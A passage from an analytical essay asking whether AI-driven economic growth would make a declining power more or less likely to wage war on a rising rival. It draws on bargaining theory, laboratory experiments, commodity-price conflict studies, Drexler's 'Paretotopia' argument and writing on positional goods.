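Many political scientists would find these results odd, because a long shadow of the future is one of their standard explanations for cooperation. Robert Axelrod popularized the argument in the 1980s with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose each player gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and a player who cheats alone gets 5. If each responds to cheating by never cooperating again,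 a player who cheats gains 2 this round and loses 2 in every later one. Cooperation is then worthwhile when δ is at least 0.5, and it becomes easier to sustain as the players care more about the future.

This argument depends on the cheated player being able to retaliate. As McBride and Skaperdas explain, threats of later punishment can't keep the peace if the victim of an attack is no longer there to carry them out. A longer future makes an attacker fear retaliation more if the loser of a war keeps its strength, but it makes victory more valuable if the loser disappears or stays weak. In Fearon's model, the balance of power also shifts, because B grows stronger even if neither player does anything wrong.

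In the First World War, the prospect of a long future may have encouraged both restraint and fighting. Axelrod argued that units which faced each other in the trenches for a long time became more restrained, since neither could get rid of the other. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the governments kept fighting after the stalemate was obvious because each hoped to dominate well into the future. The argument about the trenches is better documented, and the governments also fought to defend existing possessions and recover lost ones.

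Whether AI makes A's problem more like the trenches or a fight to the finish depends on whether the loser could still retaliate. A defeated great power with nuclear weapons could, but a state that permanently lost its ability to build advanced AI might not be able to.

### Fighting in the laboratory

Historians can't observe how much a leader values the future. Tingley mentions researchers who have used economic growth and time until the next election as stand-ins, but these also affect many other things. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the expected length of the future directly by telling players the chance that a game will continue for another round. A 75 percent chance means four rounds on average.

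McBride and Skaperdas recruited 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and paired them anonymously. Each pair competed for 100 points a round and chose once per match between "split" and "flip". A split gave each player half the points minus 30 for arms, so 20 a round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The flip destroyed 30 of the first round's points, and each player still lost 30 points to arms that round, but the winner then received the full 100 in each later round.

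With no chance of a second round, a split was worth 20 to each player and a flip 5 on average. With a 50 percent chance of continuing, a split was worth 40 and a flip 55, and with a 75 percent chance, a split was worth 80 and a flip 155. The students chose to flip 27, 63 and 66 percent of the time, respectively. Either player could force a flip, so the pairs settled peacefully in 51, 13 and 8 percent of matches.

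The jump between the first two figures is large and fits the theory, but the students were hardly more willing to flip in the longest game, even though the average gain from flipping was 75 points instead of 15. Over half of them followed the predicted pattern strictly, flipping more often in both of the longer games than in the one-round game, and 7 percent never flipped. McBride and Skaperdas mention risk aversion and a concern for equality as possible reasons for the other patterns. The students who could explain afterwards why a longer future made flipping more attractive followed the prediction more often than the others (67 against 20 percent).

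Tingley tested Fearon's model itself, also with 72 students. The player who made the offers had a 30 percent chance of winning a fight in the first round and a 70 percent chance after that. The other player could accept or fight, and a fight cost each of them a fifth of one round's prize. Half the students played with a 30 percent chance of another round, and half with a 70 percent chance. Under Fearon's condition, the declining player should always accept a good enough offer when the chance of another round is 30 percent, and always fight when it is 70 percent.

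On their second run through the experiment, students rejected first-round offers 51 percent of the time in the shorter game and 63 percent in the longer one. On the first run, the rates were 55 and 54 percent, and with both runs combined the difference could easily be chance. Even on the second run, the overall difference was only suggestive (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The evidence is better for generous offers of at least 70 percent of the prize, which students rejected 35 percent of the time in the shorter game and 61 percent in the longer one.

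The rejections in the shorter game are striking because the model predicts peace there. They happened partly because the rising players offered too little. Their offers needed to be 73 percent of the prize to be accepted, but averaged only 63 percent in the second half. Real governments could make the same mistake and go to war even when a deal acceptable to both sides was possible. Tingley thinks the students were learning, since their offers moved towards the predicted figure. In a follow-up, students who had just heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 percent more likely to reject first-round offers, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

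In both of these experiments, the destruction was small or ended with the first round. Smith and colleagues made it permanent. They had 108 students at George Mason University buy up to five units of arms, see what their opponent had bought, and then choose whether to cooperate or fight over 100 experimental dollars a round. The chance of another round was always 75 percent. In one version, a fight destroyed a tenth of the prize. In the other, it destroyed a tenth for every unit of arms that either player had bought.

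With arms at their lower price, the students chose to fight 72 percent of the time in the first version and 37.5 percent in the second. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to the link between arms and destruction, but fights in the second version were also much more destructive. Students in that version bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have destroyed about 60 percent of the prize, compared with 10 percent in the first. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people fight less when war permanently destroys much more of what they are fighting over (the destruction k measures), but weaker evidence about the link itself.

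When Smith and colleagues tripled the price of arms, the fighting rate in the second version of their experiment rose from 37.5 to 55 percent. An armed peace had become more expensive, and each fight destroyed less because the students bought fewer arms. Both changes favour war, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

| Experiment | Students | What changed | How often they chose to fight |
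|---|---|---|---|
| McBride and Skaperdas | 72 | Chance of another round: 0, 50 or 75 percent | 27, 63 and 66 percent |
| Tingley (second half) | 72 | Chance of another round: 30 or 70 percent | 51 and 63 percent |
| Smith and colleagues (cheap arms) | 108 | Destruction: fixed at a tenth, or rising with arms | 72 and 37.5 percent |

*Preventive wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2023) varied the conditions under which a declining player attacks. The game has two stages, and the rising player makes an offer in each. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could commit to later terms, as the commitment explanation predicts. They also fought fewer when they could communicate. High fighting costs almost eliminated preventive war, provided that the rising player's first offer was large enough.

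They also found that repeated interaction made preventive war less likely, which seems to contradict the other experiments. A plausible explanation is that repetition lets a player who has been treated badly respond, as in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas a longer game after a decisive war only prolongs the winner's rewards. In an earlier experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), players could remove an opponent's ability to strike back. Trade that benefited both sides reduced the risk of a confrontation but didn't necessarily prevent a costly arms race.

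### What students playing for small sums can show

In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, the students had no grievances, propaganda or generals to influence them, and the choices were called "split" and "flip". Many still fought when fighting was profitable. This supports the theory that a long future can push people towards a destructive choice without hatred or misunderstanding. But ordinary people respond to the incentive imperfectly, and more reliably once they understand it. A government with professional analysts might understand it sooner. Tingley suggests that people with more experience of shifting power might behave as the theory predicts sooner than students do, and that a sample with more conservatives might choose preventive war more often.

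The percentages don't measure how often states would go to war. In the first two sessions of McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, a student who flipped and lost was down 75 cents, and the average student took home about $30. Fearon's condition involves only proportions, but the size of the sums still matters to anyone who cares about more than the average outcome. Most people are close to risk-neutral about 75 cents, but hardly anybody is risk-neutral about the survival of their country, so these experiments can't test how leaders would weigh a chance of ruin. Smith and colleagues also rounded players' losses up to zero, which protected players from the worst results of a bad gamble.

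The experiments also changed the length of the future or the amount of destruction, and none of them made later rounds richer than the first. *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (Dong and Huang 2026) presents a study design that comes closer to A's problem. Economic integration enlarges the total that the two powers can share but also speeds up the rising power's growth, and in some versions the declining power can use sanctions to slow that growth. Dong and Huang expect medium integration to lead to preventive war, because the shift in power is large and sanctions are weak. They expect high integration to keep the peace, because the threat of severe sanctions restrains the rising power. They preregistered these hypotheses. If the hypotheses are right, enlarging the total would not be enough to keep the peace, and the declining power would also need a way to punish its rival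 later.

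## What conflict data show about richer prizes and richer livelihoods

Economies often become richer or poorer for reasons unrelated to local conflicts. For example, a frost in Brazil can raise the price of coffee in Colombia. Economists use such changes to study whether sudden wealth makes people more or less likely to fight.

When coffee prices rise, Colombian coffee workers earn more, so they give up more if they leave to fight for an armed group. When oil prices rise, towns that receive oil royalties have more money for armed groups to steal. Dube and Vargas (2009), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, call the first the opportunity cost effect and the second the rapacity effect.

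In the attack rule, c includes what fighters and their country give up by going to war, and v and F are what the winner can take. Studies of coffee and oil offer some evidence on whether the cost of war grows with the prize.

### Why the source of the money matters

Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, work out which effect prevails. Their economy has one industry that uses a lot of capital, such as oil, and one that uses a lot of labour, such as coffee. World markets set both prices. Workers can take a job in either industry or live by taking what others produce, as anyone from a car-stereo thief to a guerrilla does. The more people do this, the less each of them gets. So workers keep leaving their jobs until fighting pays no better than working, which happens when

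share of output each fighter takes = one worker's wage / (all income from capital + wages if everybody worked)

An oil boom lowers the right-hand side. As the oil industry expands, it draws capital and workers away from coffee, but coffee farms release more workers per unit of capital than oil companies want to hire. Wages therefore fall while income from capital rises. More people then join the fighters, until each fighter's share has fallen far enough to match. A coffee boom raises wages and has the opposite effect.

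One of their numerical examples has 100 workers and 100 units of capital. Solving it with oil at 90 percent of the price of coffee gives 23 workers who fight or steal. If the price of oil increases to 95 percent of the price of coffee, the number rises to 36. The country's oil is now worth more, but the value of everything it produces falls by about 5 percent because so many people have stopped working. Owners of capital still gain slightly, but workers lose about 12 percent of their income.

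Better technology in the capital-intensive industry has the same effect as a higher price. In another example, a 5 percent improvement raises the country's total output, but further improvement lowers it.

In this model, how many people fight depends only on the ratio between wages and income from capital. If both rise tenfold, the number doesn't change. This is scale invariance again, so growth reduces fighting only if enough of it goes to wages.

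The result holds only if fighting uses more labour, relative to capital, than the economy as a whole does. A guerrilla war clearly meets this condition, but a war fought mainly with missiles and drones might not.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia exported both coffee and oil during a long civil war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. Dube and Vargas recorded attacks, clashes and casualties in about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. When the world price of coffee changed, they compared how violence changed in places that grew a lot of coffee and in places that grew little or none. They did the same for oil. Fighting in one town hardly affects a world price, so any link between the two probably comes from the price affecting the fighting.

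Between 1997 and 2003 the price of coffee fell by 68 percent. Dube and Vargas estimate that, compared with places without coffee, the average coffee municipality had 8 percent more clashes as a result, 7 percent more attacks by paramilitaries, 4 percent more by guerrillas, and 6 percent more casualties. Between 1998 and 2005 the price of oil rose by 137 percent. Paramilitary attacks rose by an additional 13 percent in the average municipality that produced oil and by 27 percent in the average one that oil passed through. (These figures come from the 2009 draft of a study that Dube and Vargas published in 2013.)

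They also looked for the two effects directly. When the price of coffee fell, wages fell in coffee regions, which made it cheaper for paramilitaries to recruit. The paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the official minimum wage. When the price of oil rose, municipal revenue rose in oil regions. Armed groups took some of it through corrupt or frightened officials, and the mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets. Thieves also drilled many holes in the main oil pipeline.

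Coffee and oil differ in other ways, since oil is politically conspicuous and a group might attack it to embarrass the government. But Dube and Vargas found that violence also fell when the prices of sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco rose, and increased when the prices of coal and gold rose. They also used satellite images to check whether poorer coffee farmers had switched to growing coca, which would have brought its own violence, and found that the coffee regions had not planted more of it than other places.

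The study is convincing about where violence happened, but less so about how much there was. If a paramilitary group left a quiet farming district for an oil town, the whole difference between the two places would count as an effect of oil, even if the group was no more violent than before. The effects are also modest for such large price changes.

### Testing whole countries

*Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) compares countries, which avoids the problem of fighters who move. It found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts broke out, even when the changes were large and the countries were already at high risk. Rising prices seemed to make existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly.

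This is evidence against the idea that people start wars to capture a richer state. Bazzi and Blattman suggest that governments with more money fight rebels more effectively, and that individuals have less reason to keep fighting when incomes rise. In an earlier version of the paper, which also covers coups, Bazzi and Blattman (2011) call the evidence for any of these mechanisms "weak at best" and argue that publication bias has probably distorted the research, because striking results are easier to publish than null ones.

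Part of the dispute is about how to weight commodities. Bazzi and Blattman let each commodity's weight change with its share of a country's exports. With fixed weights, the same data suggest that falling prices do lead to civil wars. That would support the opportunity cost effect, but it would not be evidence that a richer state attracts more rebels.

The null result is worth taking seriously here because a rebel leader who wants to capture a state's revenue is more like A's government than a pipeline thief is. It also suggests a point that is easy to miss in the attack rule: the owner of new wealth can spend it on defence before anyone attacks. If B gets both richer and better defended, F rises while q falls.

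### What the studies find together

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, tried to settle the disagreement by combining the research. They found 376 relevant studies and kept the 46 that compared places over time as Dube and Vargas did, using price changes that local fighting was unlikely to have caused. They could convert 88 estimates from 37 of these studies to a common scale, the change in conflict, in standard deviations, per one-standard-deviation rise in price.

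| Commodity | Estimates | Average for these studies | Average allowing for real differences between studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021* | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | 0.010* | 0.010* |
| Small-scale mining | 16 | 0.004* | 0.004 |
| Industrial mining | 4 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Several types together | 10 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| All types, counted equally | 88 | −0.001 | 0.004 |

Across all commodities, the effect of price changes on conflict is close to zero. This overall figure combines two opposite effects that Dal Bó and Dal Bó predicted: conflict falls when farm prices rise and increases when oil prices rise.

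The first average gives more weight to precise studies and describes only the cases that researchers have examined. The second assumes that the true effect varies from case to case, so it is a better guide to a new case. The effect of oil is the same in both, but the effect of farm prices is less than half as large in the second and could be due to chance.

These numbers look small because conflict is rare in most places and the studies have a lot of random variation. Blair and colleagues apply the averages to two booms. A 116 percent rise in the price of oil would mean about 16 percent more paramilitary attacks. A 191 percent rise in the price of coffee would mean about 55 percent fewer attacks, or roughly 24 percent fewer with the smaller farm average.

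For A's question, it matters whether the evidence compares countries or districts within them. In studies that compare whole countries, higher farm prices reduce conflict by 0.021 in both kinds of average. The effect of oil is stronger within countries (0.011, from nine estimates) than between them (0.005), but the between-country figure comes from only four estimates and is too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or 0.011. So there is reasonably good country-level evidence that better livelihoods reduce conflict, while the evidence that oil causes conflict is mostly about where within a country it occurs.

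Evidence from mining suggests that rapacity also depends on how easily the goods can be taken. Small-scale diamond and gold mining employs many people, which should discourage conflict, but armed groups can carry off what the miners dig up. Conflict rises slightly with the prices of these minerals, although the result disappears if one very precise study gets less weight. Blair and colleagues found no effect for industrial mines, which need engineers and heavy equipment. They suggest that rebels may find these mines too difficult to run, but they warn against reading much into a finding based on four estimates.

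How people produce a good can matter more than which good it is. Blair and colleagues cite a study in which higher banana prices made conflict worse only where the bananas grew on large plantations. A higher price can also help some people and harm others. *Food fights*, an International Growth Centre summary of research on Africa, reports that higher food prices reduce large-scale conflict over territory in farming areas, where people sell food, and increase it in cities, where they buy it. Fights over the food itself become more common in both places.

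### Wars between states

Almost all of this evidence is about civil wars. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015) study wars between states in *The geography of interstate resource wars*. They start from the fact that an invader usually takes land near the border first. If one country's oilfield lies ten kilometres from the border and its neighbour's lies five hundred kilometres inland, the neighbour could win an oilfield with a small advance, but the first country could not. Their theory predicts more conflict when at least one country has oil, when the oil lies near the border, and, if both have it, when one country's oil is much nearer the border than the other's. They measured the distance of oilfields from shared borders and found that the presence and position of oil helped to predict conflicts after the Second World War.

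The value of the oil is only part of what makes it tempting, and a country whose wealth is easy to seize is in more danger than one whose wealth is hard to reach. Companies can build data centres far from any border. The evidence on oilfields doesn't show whether an attacker could capture and keep AI wealth, but it gives no reason to assume that a bigger prize is always more tempting.

The price of a resource also depends on how scarce it is. Acemoglu and several co-authors have developed a theory of resource wars in which the elasticity of demand, or how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, determines whether growing scarcity leads to war.

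Suppose a country has 100 barrels of oil left and each sells for $10, so the prize is worth $1,000. Later it has only 80 barrels. If buyers badly need oil and a 1 percent rise in price reduces demand by only half a percent, the price climbs to about $15.60 and the prize grows to $1,250. If buyers can easily switch to something else and a 1 percent rise in price reduces demand by 2 percent, the price reaches only about $11.20 and the prize shrinks to $894.

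If AI makes something ten times more plentiful and people don't want much more of it, its total value falls, as with the American farm produce that MacAskill and Moorhouse mention. There would be no reason to start a war over nearly free legal advice, for example. But things that AI can't multiply quickly, such as minerals or suitable land, could become more valuable and therefore more tempting to seize.

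### Income that machines earn

No study has measured how income from advanced AI affects conflict, so applying these results to A and B is an inference. If machines did most of the work, most income would go to the owners of chips, robots and power plants. This would resemble an oil boom more than a coffee boom, because the prize would become much larger while the wages people gave up by fighting would grow slowly or even fall.

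A country could lose much less output by sending workers to war if machines earned most of its income. Suppose it sends a tenth of its workers for two years. If workers earn 60 percent of national income, the country loses output worth 12 percent of one year's income. If machines have pushed the workers' share down to 10 percent, it loses only 2 percent. Unless the enemy destroys them, its machines keep producing while the workers are away.

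The inference fails if AI makes human work more valuable, for instance because people want human nurses and teachers and can afford many more of them. The boom would then be more like a rise in coffee prices. The inference may also fail if machines do the fighting too, because war would no longer be more labour-intensive than the rest of the economy, a condition that Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model requires.

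Governments could also make an oil boom's effect on fighting more like that of a coffee boom. In the same model, a subsidy for people in ordinary jobs, funded by a tax on owners of capital, reduces fighting. An equal payment to everybody doesn't, because fighters receive it too. By the same reasoning, if B shared its AI wealth with A, this would discourage an attack only if A would lose its share by attacking.

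The comparison with oil is limited because a rebel group has to attract recruits who could earn a wage elsewhere, while a government can conscript people. The wages conscripts give up may therefore matter less to a government's decision than casualties or lost elections do. That would weaken the opportunity cost effect for A, whichever sort of boom it has.

The countries in the combined research were also on average 40 percent as rich as the world as a whole, and two-thirds more prone to war. A coffee picker who can barely feed his family may join an armed group for food and clothing, as some former Colombian guerrillas said they had. Few people in a country close to building AGI would do that, so a change in pay seems unlikely to affect recruitment there as it does in Colombia.

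Nuclear weapons make a bigger difference. A paramilitary group that raided an oil town risked some of its men and could try again next month. The studies therefore measure how people respond to a richer prize when fighting puts little at risk. Even a large percentage increase in small raids wouldn't show that a government would risk losing its cities for a proportionately larger prize.

The difference in timing suggests the opposite. Blair and colleagues note that their studies measure the immediate effects of price changes. When coffee is expensive, the prize and wages rise together. But people expect the post-AI future before it arrives, so the prize has already grown while wages have not.

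Suppose a group is deciding whether to fight for farmland that would yield later harvests worth 2,000 in total. If it fights, it loses this year's harvest of 100, or 5 percent of the prize. If a drought halves this year's harvest, the loss falls to 2.5 percent. If there is no drought but the group learns of a new seed that will multiply all later harvests by ten, the loss falls to 0.5 percent. In this comparison, expecting to be rich later has the same effect as being poor now. The students in the laboratory faced a similar choice when a longer future made a single costly fight more profitable.

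The finding that a fall in coffee prices leads to violence may therefore be relevant to A's problem, although nobody in A is becoming poorer. But the comparison counts only this year's harvest as a cost. Anyone who might die in the war would also risk losing the good harvests to come, and a war that ruined the soil would destroy those harvests for the winner too.

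## Whether abundance makes a larger share less worth fighting for

A's first adviser argued that a modest share of a much richer world would be enough for A. The attack rule can't account for this argument because it treats every additional share of the future as worth the same, while most people value a second million less than the first.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term effects of technology, has developed this idea furthest. He presented it in a talk in London (Drexler 2018) and returned to it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so that whatever one gains the other loses, and then lets the stock grow.

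Suppose two parties each start with half of the stock. If the stock grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. If the stock instead grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other party with 200 times what it had. Drexler calls the region where every party gains enormously "Paretotopia", after the economists' term "Pareto improvement", which means a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody.

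He compares these outcomes using the logarithm of wealth, which counts every doubling as an equal gain. The table shows one party's gain in doublings.

| Share of the new total | Total grows 1.5-fold | Total grows 1000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.43 | 10.81 |
| 50 percent | 0.58 | 9.97 |
| 10 percent | −1.74 | 7.64 |

Moving from a 50 percent share to a 90 percent share is worth 0.85 of a doubling in both columns. In the poorer future, that is more than the gain from a fair share of the growth. In the richer future, it is about a twelfth of that gain, and getting a reasonable share at all matters most.

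Drexler adds that greed is risky, because trying to take nearly everything creates a conflict that would not otherwise happen. Suppose A expects an equal share in peacetime, gets 90 percent of the total if it attacks and wins, and keeps only today's holdings if it fails. At 1.5-fold growth, A should attack if its chance of failure is below 59 percent. At thousandfold growth, the limit is 8 percent, and few wars between strong states are that safe. With a 60 percent chance of winning, A would keep the peace if it expected growth of more than about 2.4-fold.

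### What the argument needs

Drexler also makes a stronger claim, that the difference between a half share and a nine-tenths share comes to seem small. In a note to his essay, he concedes that a logarithmic utility function doesn't imply this, because it assigns equal value to a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year and a rise from $100 million to $200 million. He thinks most people would be far keener on the first. He concludes that an outcome's perceived value depends on the position from which people judge it, and that his argument applies to people who judge the future from their present position.

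He is probably right about the preference, but a fixed scale of value can also produce it if the scale flattens faster than the logarithm. If γ, the measure of risk aversion introduced earlier, is 2, the second of his two doublings is worth only a thousandth of the first. So the stronger claim holds both for leaders who judge everything from their present position and for leaders who value extra wealth much less as they grow richer.

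Drexler's note says the argument also requires leaders to face, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion rather than a series of small ones. A thousandfold expansion is roughly ten doublings. If A's government reconsidered a grab at every doubling, with only that doubling at stake, it would accept up to a 46 percent chance of failure each time. Even at 30 percent growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 26 years. Leaders who look only five years ahead would expect the economy to grow about 3.7-fold and would accept up to a 31 percent chance of failure. The argument is therefore much weaker for impatient governments, unless growth is far faster.

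The argument also holds only if a failed grab shuts A out of the abundance. If A kept a tenth of the new total after failing, instead of its current holdings, scale invariance would apply, and A's limit would be 27 percent however rich the world became.

The prospects must also be widely understood in advance. In 2018, Drexler thought serious policymakers were unwilling to discuss such growth. He wanted researchers and officials to draft agreements through unofficial talks, so that when events discredited the old assumptions, governments would have other policies ready and know that their rivals knew about them too.

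### A state that expects nothing

Drexler's grabber would do well in peacetime, but A's leaders may fear that they won't. Suppose they expect B to take all the gains while A stays exactly as rich as it is today. If A fights and wins, it gets 90 percent of the new total. If it is defeated, it is left with half of its present holdings, a loss of one doubling.

Peace is now worth zero doublings to A, and victory is worth 1.43 at 1.5-fold growth, so A should fight if its chance of winning is above 1/(1 + 1.43), or 41 percent. At thousandfold growth, victory is worth 10.81 doublings, and a chance of 8.5 percent is enough. High growth therefore makes an excluded state willing to gamble at very poor odds, even though it makes a state with a fair share almost unwilling to gamble.

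The 8.5 percent depends heavily on how bad defeat would be. If defeat cost A all but a thousandth of its present wealth, A would need an 87 percent chance of winning at 1.5-fold growth and 48 percent at thousandfold growth. The required chance still falls as the future gets richer, but few people would call a 48 percent threshold reckless.

Some share between a fair one and nothing would be just enough to satisfy A. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning and would lose half its holdings in defeat. At 1.5-fold growth, it would insist on 46 percent of the total. At thousandfold growth, it would settle for 3.4 percent, which is still 68 times what it has today, whereas a risk-neutral government would demand 54 percent. So if returns diminish, abundance lets B satisfy A with a much smaller share, provided A can count on receiving it, which is a separate problem.

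The results depend heavily on how fast returns diminish, so the next table repeats both calculations for three kinds of government. The first values wealth in proportion to its amount, the second values each doubling of wealth equally, and the third has a γ of 2.

| How A values wealth | Highest acceptable chance of failure for a grab: 1.5-fold | 1000-fold | Lowest acceptable chance of winning if excluded: 1.5-fold | 1000-fold |
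|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 71% | 44% | 23% | 0.03% |
| By doublings | 59% | 8% | 41% | 8.5% |
| γ = 2 | 47% | 0.04% | 61% | 50% |

Growth reduces greed and increases the fear of exclusion in every row, but by very different amounts. For the government with a γ of 2, gaining unlimited wealth would be no better than losing half its wealth would be bad. It would therefore never fight at worse than even odds, no matter how large the boom it would otherwise be shut out of. It also becomes almost unwilling to grab a larger share. In a very rich world, a government that values wealth in proportion to its amount would risk a grab with a 44 percent chance of failure, and if excluded it would fight with a one in 3,600 chance of winning.

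(That last figure is absurd as a prediction. It arises because losing half of today's holdings is trivial beside a thousandfold fortune, and no government would think of defeat as trivial.)

Peace is safest if leaders eventually want no more. Some desires do fade once they are met, as Drexler notes, but others may not.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Some goods stay scarce even as industry expands. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in a 1976 book but never clearly defined the term. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his idea, taking positional goods to be scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. Hirsch's examples include old master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. People get such goods by ranking above others in something else, usually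 wealth. If two houses in a sought-after district come up for sale, the two highest bidders get them, however rich everyone else is.

If A and B bid for 100 islands with equal funds, each gets 50. If both become a thousand times richer, the price rises a thousandfold and each still gets 50. But if B has nine times as much money as A, B gets 90 islands and A gets 10. A's smaller share of the money leaves it with 40 fewer islands, and growth does not reduce that loss.

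Hirsch called competition for positional goods a zero-sum game. Tyssedal points out that this is not quite accurate where supply can grow a little. But he also stresses Hirsch's view that the competition is often worse than zero-sum, because people spend more and more effort on winning the same prizes. For example, more people may study for longer to compete for leadership jobs without increasing the number of those jobs.

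Tyssedal, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, has since argued in *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026) that AI cannot end scarcity. Rendall and colleagues cite Tyssedal to balance Drexler. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also predicts that scarcity will last, because it defines a scarce good as one with a price above zero. Besides land, it mentions originals, which people value partly because owning one gives them status.

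A's strait fits Hirsch's idea well. Drexler told his audience that in a world of great abundance, policies that lead to fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd. That is convincing for seabed resources if AI makes substitutes cheap, but less so for a sea's position, which nobody can reproduce. Even so, Tyssedal notes that a fixed supply matters little in practice when good substitutes exist. If cheap aircraft or tunnels let cargo avoid the strait, A could lose it without losing much.

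Hirsch may also have counted too many goods as positional. The blog post *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth* (2016) calls his definition far too broad because he applied it to the growth of college education, where only the places at particular universities such as Harvard and Yale are limited. The same caution applies to countries, since only one can have the largest economy but any number can have long-lived people and good hospitals.

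Drexler accepts that the desire for status limits how far abundance can align people's goals, but he answers that everyone can keep their rank while living far better. He imagines billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft, and he insists that he is serious.

This answer works for people who want comfort and some status, but not for someone who mainly wants to be first. Plutarch reports that Julius Caesar, passing a poor village, said he would rather be the first man there than the second man in Rome. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift define positional goods by relative standing instead of fixed supply, and *Priority and Position* quotes their conclusion that growth cannot improve the position of the worse off in such goods. A government that cared only about its share of the world's wealth would make the same choices as the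 one in the first row of the table. However rich the world became, it would still risk a grab with a 44 percent chance of failure.

### Aims without a ceiling

Other aims have no ceiling because people can always create more of what they value. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an article from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, considers how people might spend the resources of distant galaxies. It supposes that food, shelter and personal luxuries bring them steeply diminishing returns, but that each person also has a private project whose value rises in proportion to the money spent on it. The project could be simulated copies of oneself or communities that live according to one's own culture.

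In Forethought's example, a person's satisfaction from basic goods is the square root of the dollars spent on them, and every dollar spent on a private project adds 0.025. The 400th dollar spent on basics also adds 0.025, so the person spends everything beyond $400 on the project. That is 96 percent of the money for someone with $10,000 and practically all of it for a billionaire. A person's returns to money can therefore diminish strongly while they are poor and stop diminishing once they are rich.

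Forethought thinks such preferences might become dominant. People who have them would soon satisfy their other wants and then spend nearly everything on these preferences. They would also accept riskier strategies for gaining resources than other people would, and so might end up owning most resources. If A's leaders wanted as many people as possible to live under their religion or constitution, nine tenths of the future would be worth 1.8 times as much to them as half, and Drexler's argument would barely apply to them.

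Yet A and B might also value some of the same things. In another of Forethought's examples, a million people each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy spent on a private project a thousand times as much as one spent on a good that everyone cares about, such as civilisations full of happy people. If everyone spends their galaxy on the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of it, which they value a thousand times as much as one galaxy spent on their private project. Forethought uses the term "moral public goods" for things whose existence people value regardless of who provides them.

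Two governments would gain much less from pooling their resources than a million people would. If A and B each control half the future, an agreement to spend everything on a shared good is worthwhile for A only if A values that good more than half as much as its own project. Forethought also describes a nationalist who values benefits to his nation at a hundredth of his private project and benefits to the whole world at a ten-thousandth. He does better by cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists than with all ten billion people on Earth. Such cooperation could make a country more united in a contest with its rival.

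Shared values can still make war less attractive, because A then loses less when B controls resources. Suppose that A values every unit of wealth equally and expects half of the future in peacetime. War would give it a 60 percent chance of winning nine tenths of the future, and nothing if it lost. If A puts no value on what B does with its share, it will fight unless war would destroy more than 7.4 percent of the future. If A values B's use of resources half as much as its own, that threshold falls to 2.6 percent.

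Forethought raises several doubts about its own argument. Everyone would prefer to let others pay for the shared good. Governments solve this by collecting taxes, but nobody can tax A and B. A group with shared values is easier to threaten, because an enemy can target something all its members care about. People today rarely give much more to charity when they learn that it does far more good per dollar than they thought, which suggests that they reserve a fixed fraction of their spending for such causes. If that continued, making shared goods cheaper would not lead anyone to spend a larger part of their income on them.

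The concern about limitless aims is also rather remote from a decision to attack B this year, because the politicians making that decision would have little reason to think about distant galaxies. They would think about security, prosperity and their country's standing, and perhaps about spreading its institutions. Diminishing returns most clearly weaken the desire for prosperity. There is little evidence on how quickly leaders lose interest in the other aims, and Forethought says it is very uncertain what people will want after superintelligence.

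### Being rich beside someone richer

A government that doesn't want to dominate others may still want a large share so that nobody can dominate it. In Drexler's thousandfold future, a state with a tenth of the total has a rival nine times richer. If military strength depends on relative wealth, A's second adviser has a reason to fight for a larger share even if A's citizens would have all the comfort they want.

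Drexler admits that the value people place on power over others remains a problem, and he links it to these fears. He maintains that defence can become strong enough for unequal countries to live safely side by side, and that one actor's resources need not threaten another's security. If defending a country cost a tenth as much as attacking it, country A could hold out against a rival, B, that was nine times richer by spending the same proportion of its wealth on arms, because A would need only a tenth of B's spending and would have a ninth. If defence cost half as much as attack, A would have to spend 4.5 times as large a proportion of its wealth as B.

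Drexler does not work out how states could achieve this. His essay calls for further research, and in the talk he said that purely defensive systems were possible in principle but that policymakers would not yet believe in them. The analysts whom Rendall and colleagues discuss disagree about whether AI would help attackers or defenders. Some fear that it would help attackers, for instance by making it possible to invent new biological weapons, or to find and destroy the submarines and mobile missiles that protect a nuclear power. Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, even against superintelligence. If he is right, a nuclear-armed A could be much poorer than B and still be secure. Otherwise, A's leaders would have to worry about the size of B's share, however large their own.

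## What a war would destroy: present assets or the future itself

If A fought B and won, it would still lose k, the share of the future that the war destroys. Earlier, k was a tenth in one example and six tenths in another. To judge which is closer to the truth, A's leaders need to know what kinds of damage k includes.

Suppose a war destroys a chip plant and kills 500 of its engineers. The plant and the lives are present losses, so they are part of c in the attack rule. If losing the plant also delays AGI by three years, everyone who would have benefited has to wait, and a future that comes later is worth less today. If the war does so much damage that the post-AI future never comes, all of F is lost.

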